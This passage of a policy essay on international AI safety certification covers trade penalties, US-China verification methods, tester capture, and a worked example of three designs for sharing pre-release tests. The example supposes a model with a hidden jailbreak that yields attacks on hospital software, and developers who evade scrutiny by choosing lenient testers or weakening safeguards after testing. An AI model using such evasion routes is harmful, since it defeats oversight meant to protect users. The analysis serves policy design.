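Certified states would ban imports of goods from uncertified ones if AI had played a part anywhere in the supply chain. They could also stop exporting advanced chips and other inputs to those states. Trager and colleagues suggest making both restrictions a condition of certification, so a state that continued such trade with an uncertified state could lose its own certificate.

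This would change what a developer gains by moving. Suppose a lax country saves a developer $50 million a year in testing, but its products can't enter certified markets where it earns $2 billion. The developer would lose far more than it saved. Companies already in the lax country would also have a strong reason to lobby for stricter rules, whereas competition between regulators ordinarily leads to looser ones.

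International aviation has a milder version of this. When American officials find that a country's aviation authority doesn't meet international standards, that country's airlines can't add flights to the United States. The threat works because most countries need access to the American market more than the United States needs their airlines.

The United States has most of the frontier AI developers and would be the hardest country to punish. If Norway banned every product made with help from American AI, it would lose much of its software, with little effect on the United States. The EU, Britain, Japan and Canada would have more influence together, but each would prefer the others to bear the cost of a trade war.

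A narrower ban would be more credible. Certified states could restrict only frontier models and services built directly on them, and exempt products such as cars whose designers used a chatbot. They also have some influence over the supply of chips, because the Netherlands, which signed both the September and November statements, is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. But using that influence against the United States would invite retaliation, and a Dutch government seems very unlikely to try it over a missed safety test.

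Other countries would also learn little about any particular model from a country's certification. The FAA, which approved the 737 MAX, would surely have earned a certificate before the plane's crashes. An inspector would have to examine individual test files, as ESMA's reviewers did in Malta, as well as budgets and rulebooks.

### Checking a rival's promises

An international inspector would need access to Chinese and American developers, and neither government would easily grant it. Shih, Song and ten other researchers considered how the two countries might check each other's commitments. Two of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and José Jaime Villalobos, had also worked on the 2023 certification proposal.

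*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts by turning broad goals into claims that somebody can check. "Testers ran these 300 attacks on this version before its release" could be such a claim, unlike "This model is safe."

Proposed methods of verification rely on oversight, proofs or infrastructure. An inspector might watch a test or examine its records. A cryptographic proof might let a developer show that a certain model produced a certain score without handing over the model. Chips or data-centre equipment might record how much computing power a training run used.

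Shih and colleagues consider these approaches complementary. They find that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that developing practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and discussion with the authorities. They therefore propose working towards verification rather than a system that the two governments could start using in 2027.

Even perfect verification would show only that a developer had kept its promise to run a test, and the test could still miss a dangerous capability. China and the United States could still benefit from starting with simple checks, such as whether a test took place, because each would then have less reason to suspect the other of skipping it.

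Britain also wants to develop AI verification. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office promised more details of its support in the coming months. It confirmed on 12 October that AISI was evaluating the latest models, following work with developers and the US government. This supports the Telegraph's report of an American reversal, but doesn't show whether any of the tests took place before release.

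### Sovereignty, secrecy and captured testers

Some governments will object that foreigners shouldn't decide what their citizens can use. This is a good argument against automatic recognition, but a weak one against sharing results. Chemicals regulators have long separated the two. Under a 1981 OECD decision, member countries must accept safety data from one another's laboratories if the tests followed agreed methods, but each country still makes its own decision about the chemical.

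The sovereignty objection is harder to answer for the United States, which wants to secure its own systems before foreign testers see a model. Vetted staff and a secure testing site would reduce the risk of leaks but not eliminate it. In return, the United States would get more people looking for flaws. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities in its pre-release tests.

Keeping test questions secret also makes it harder for countries to trust each other's results. But an institute could publish a digital fingerprint of its questions before testing. Another institute that later received the questions in confidence could recompute the fingerprint to confirm that they hadn't changed. It would still need its own experts to judge whether the questions were any good.

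Testers may also become too sympathetic to developers, who can hire them, pay them or decide whether they get access to the next model. One writer of the Carnegie report about California's law has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. There is no sign that this affected the report, but testing institutes recruit from the same small group of experts.

Governments could reduce this problem by assigning testers and paying them from a common fund to which all developers contribute. They could also require a waiting period before testers join a company whose model they have examined. Waiting periods would make it harder to recruit testers, since few specialists will accept a civil-service salary and then a year without work. Assigning testers is probably more useful, because developers could no longer reward lenient testers with more business.

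### One model under three designs

Suppose an American developer has finished a model with a hidden flaw. A certain jailbreak makes it write working attacks on hospital software. The developer wants to sell the model in the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada, whose institutes differ in how hard they search for such flaws. The figures in this example are invented and don't describe the real institutes.

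| Institute | Chance of finding the jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Britain | 80% |
| United States | 70% |
| Japan | 60% |
| Canada | 40% |

If an institute finds the jailbreak, it refuses approval until the developer fixes it. The four countries could combine their work in several ways, which give the developer and the governments different opportunities.

| Step | Any approval counts everywhere | Shared data, separate decisions | Joint test, hosts can suspend |
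|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tester | Developer picks the most lenient | Developer picks, but hosts see how thorough the test was | Developer has no choice |
| Getting access | US can shut out foreign testers, yet its own approval opens every market | US can prevent hosts from running extra tests | US can prevent the whole joint test |
| Deciding on release | One member approves, and hosts can't refuse | Each host can refuse | Model goes on sale unless a host suspends it |
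| After release | Only the approving member can withdraw approval | Each host can act in its own market | Each host can suspend sales in its own market |

If any country's approval counts everywhere, the developer takes the model to Canada, where the institute misses the flaw 60% of the time. When it does, users in all four countries get the dangerous model. If the developer can also try the other institutes after a refusal, the flaw gets through about 87% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). A shared register that made the first verdict final would bring that chance back to 60%, and also assigning the institute at random would cut it to 37.5%.

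When countries share data but decide separately, the developer can still start in Canada. But British officials would see that the Canadian testers had spent only a week on jailbreaks, and could run more tests themselves. The flaw then reaches British users only if both institutes miss it, which happens 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.2). The chance is also 12% in Japan if Britain shares its findings before launch and Japan acts on them. If Japan relies only on the Canadian data, the chance is 60%.

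The developer could respond by launching in Japan first and in Britain later, or by asking Canada for a report too short to reveal much. A shared minimum standard for the contents of reports would help prevent uninformative ones. Countries with no testing staff would still have trouble judging a report, and might copy the judgment of whichever neighbour they trusted most.

With a joint test, the developer can't choose an institute. If the four institutes search independently, they all miss the flaw only 1.4% of the time. If they all use the British method, they could all miss it as much as 20% of the time. They would therefore do better to share the model and their findings but search in different ways. They would also need to agree beforehand on confidentiality, staffing and a deadline, which GFIN's members had not done.

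The developer could still avoid some scrutiny by submitting a heavily protected version and weakening the safeguards after the test, or by leaving out a country that seemed likely to suspend sales. Hosts could require a new test after major changes. But their power to suspend sales would do little against an open-weight model, so they would have to finish the joint test and raise any objections before its release.

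A joint test is also the easiest of the three for the United States to stop, since one order barring foreigners from the model would shut out three institutes at once. The other members would then have to choose between an untested model and no model. They did not have that choice during the June ban. State Secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to the Dutch parliament that Dutch and other European users had lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 solely because of an American decision, which Europeans had no say in and no right to appeal.

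The members could agree in advance on what to do if this happened. For example, they might accept the American institute's full test data for a model that posed moderate risks, but keep a more dangerous one off their markets until their own testers had examined it. A developer would take that threat more seriously from Britain, Japan and Canada together than from Britain alone. The three would also need to keep to the agreement when their own companies complained that American competitors already had the model.

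Sharing data while deciding separately is probably the most realistic place to start, because it requires no joint staff and no country gives up its power to refuse. The Paris signatories have already promised to publish some findings in a common format, so they could begin by adding the details that another country's testers would need to repeat the tests. They would have to exchange sensitive details privately, and the United States, which has not signed, would still control access to most of the models.
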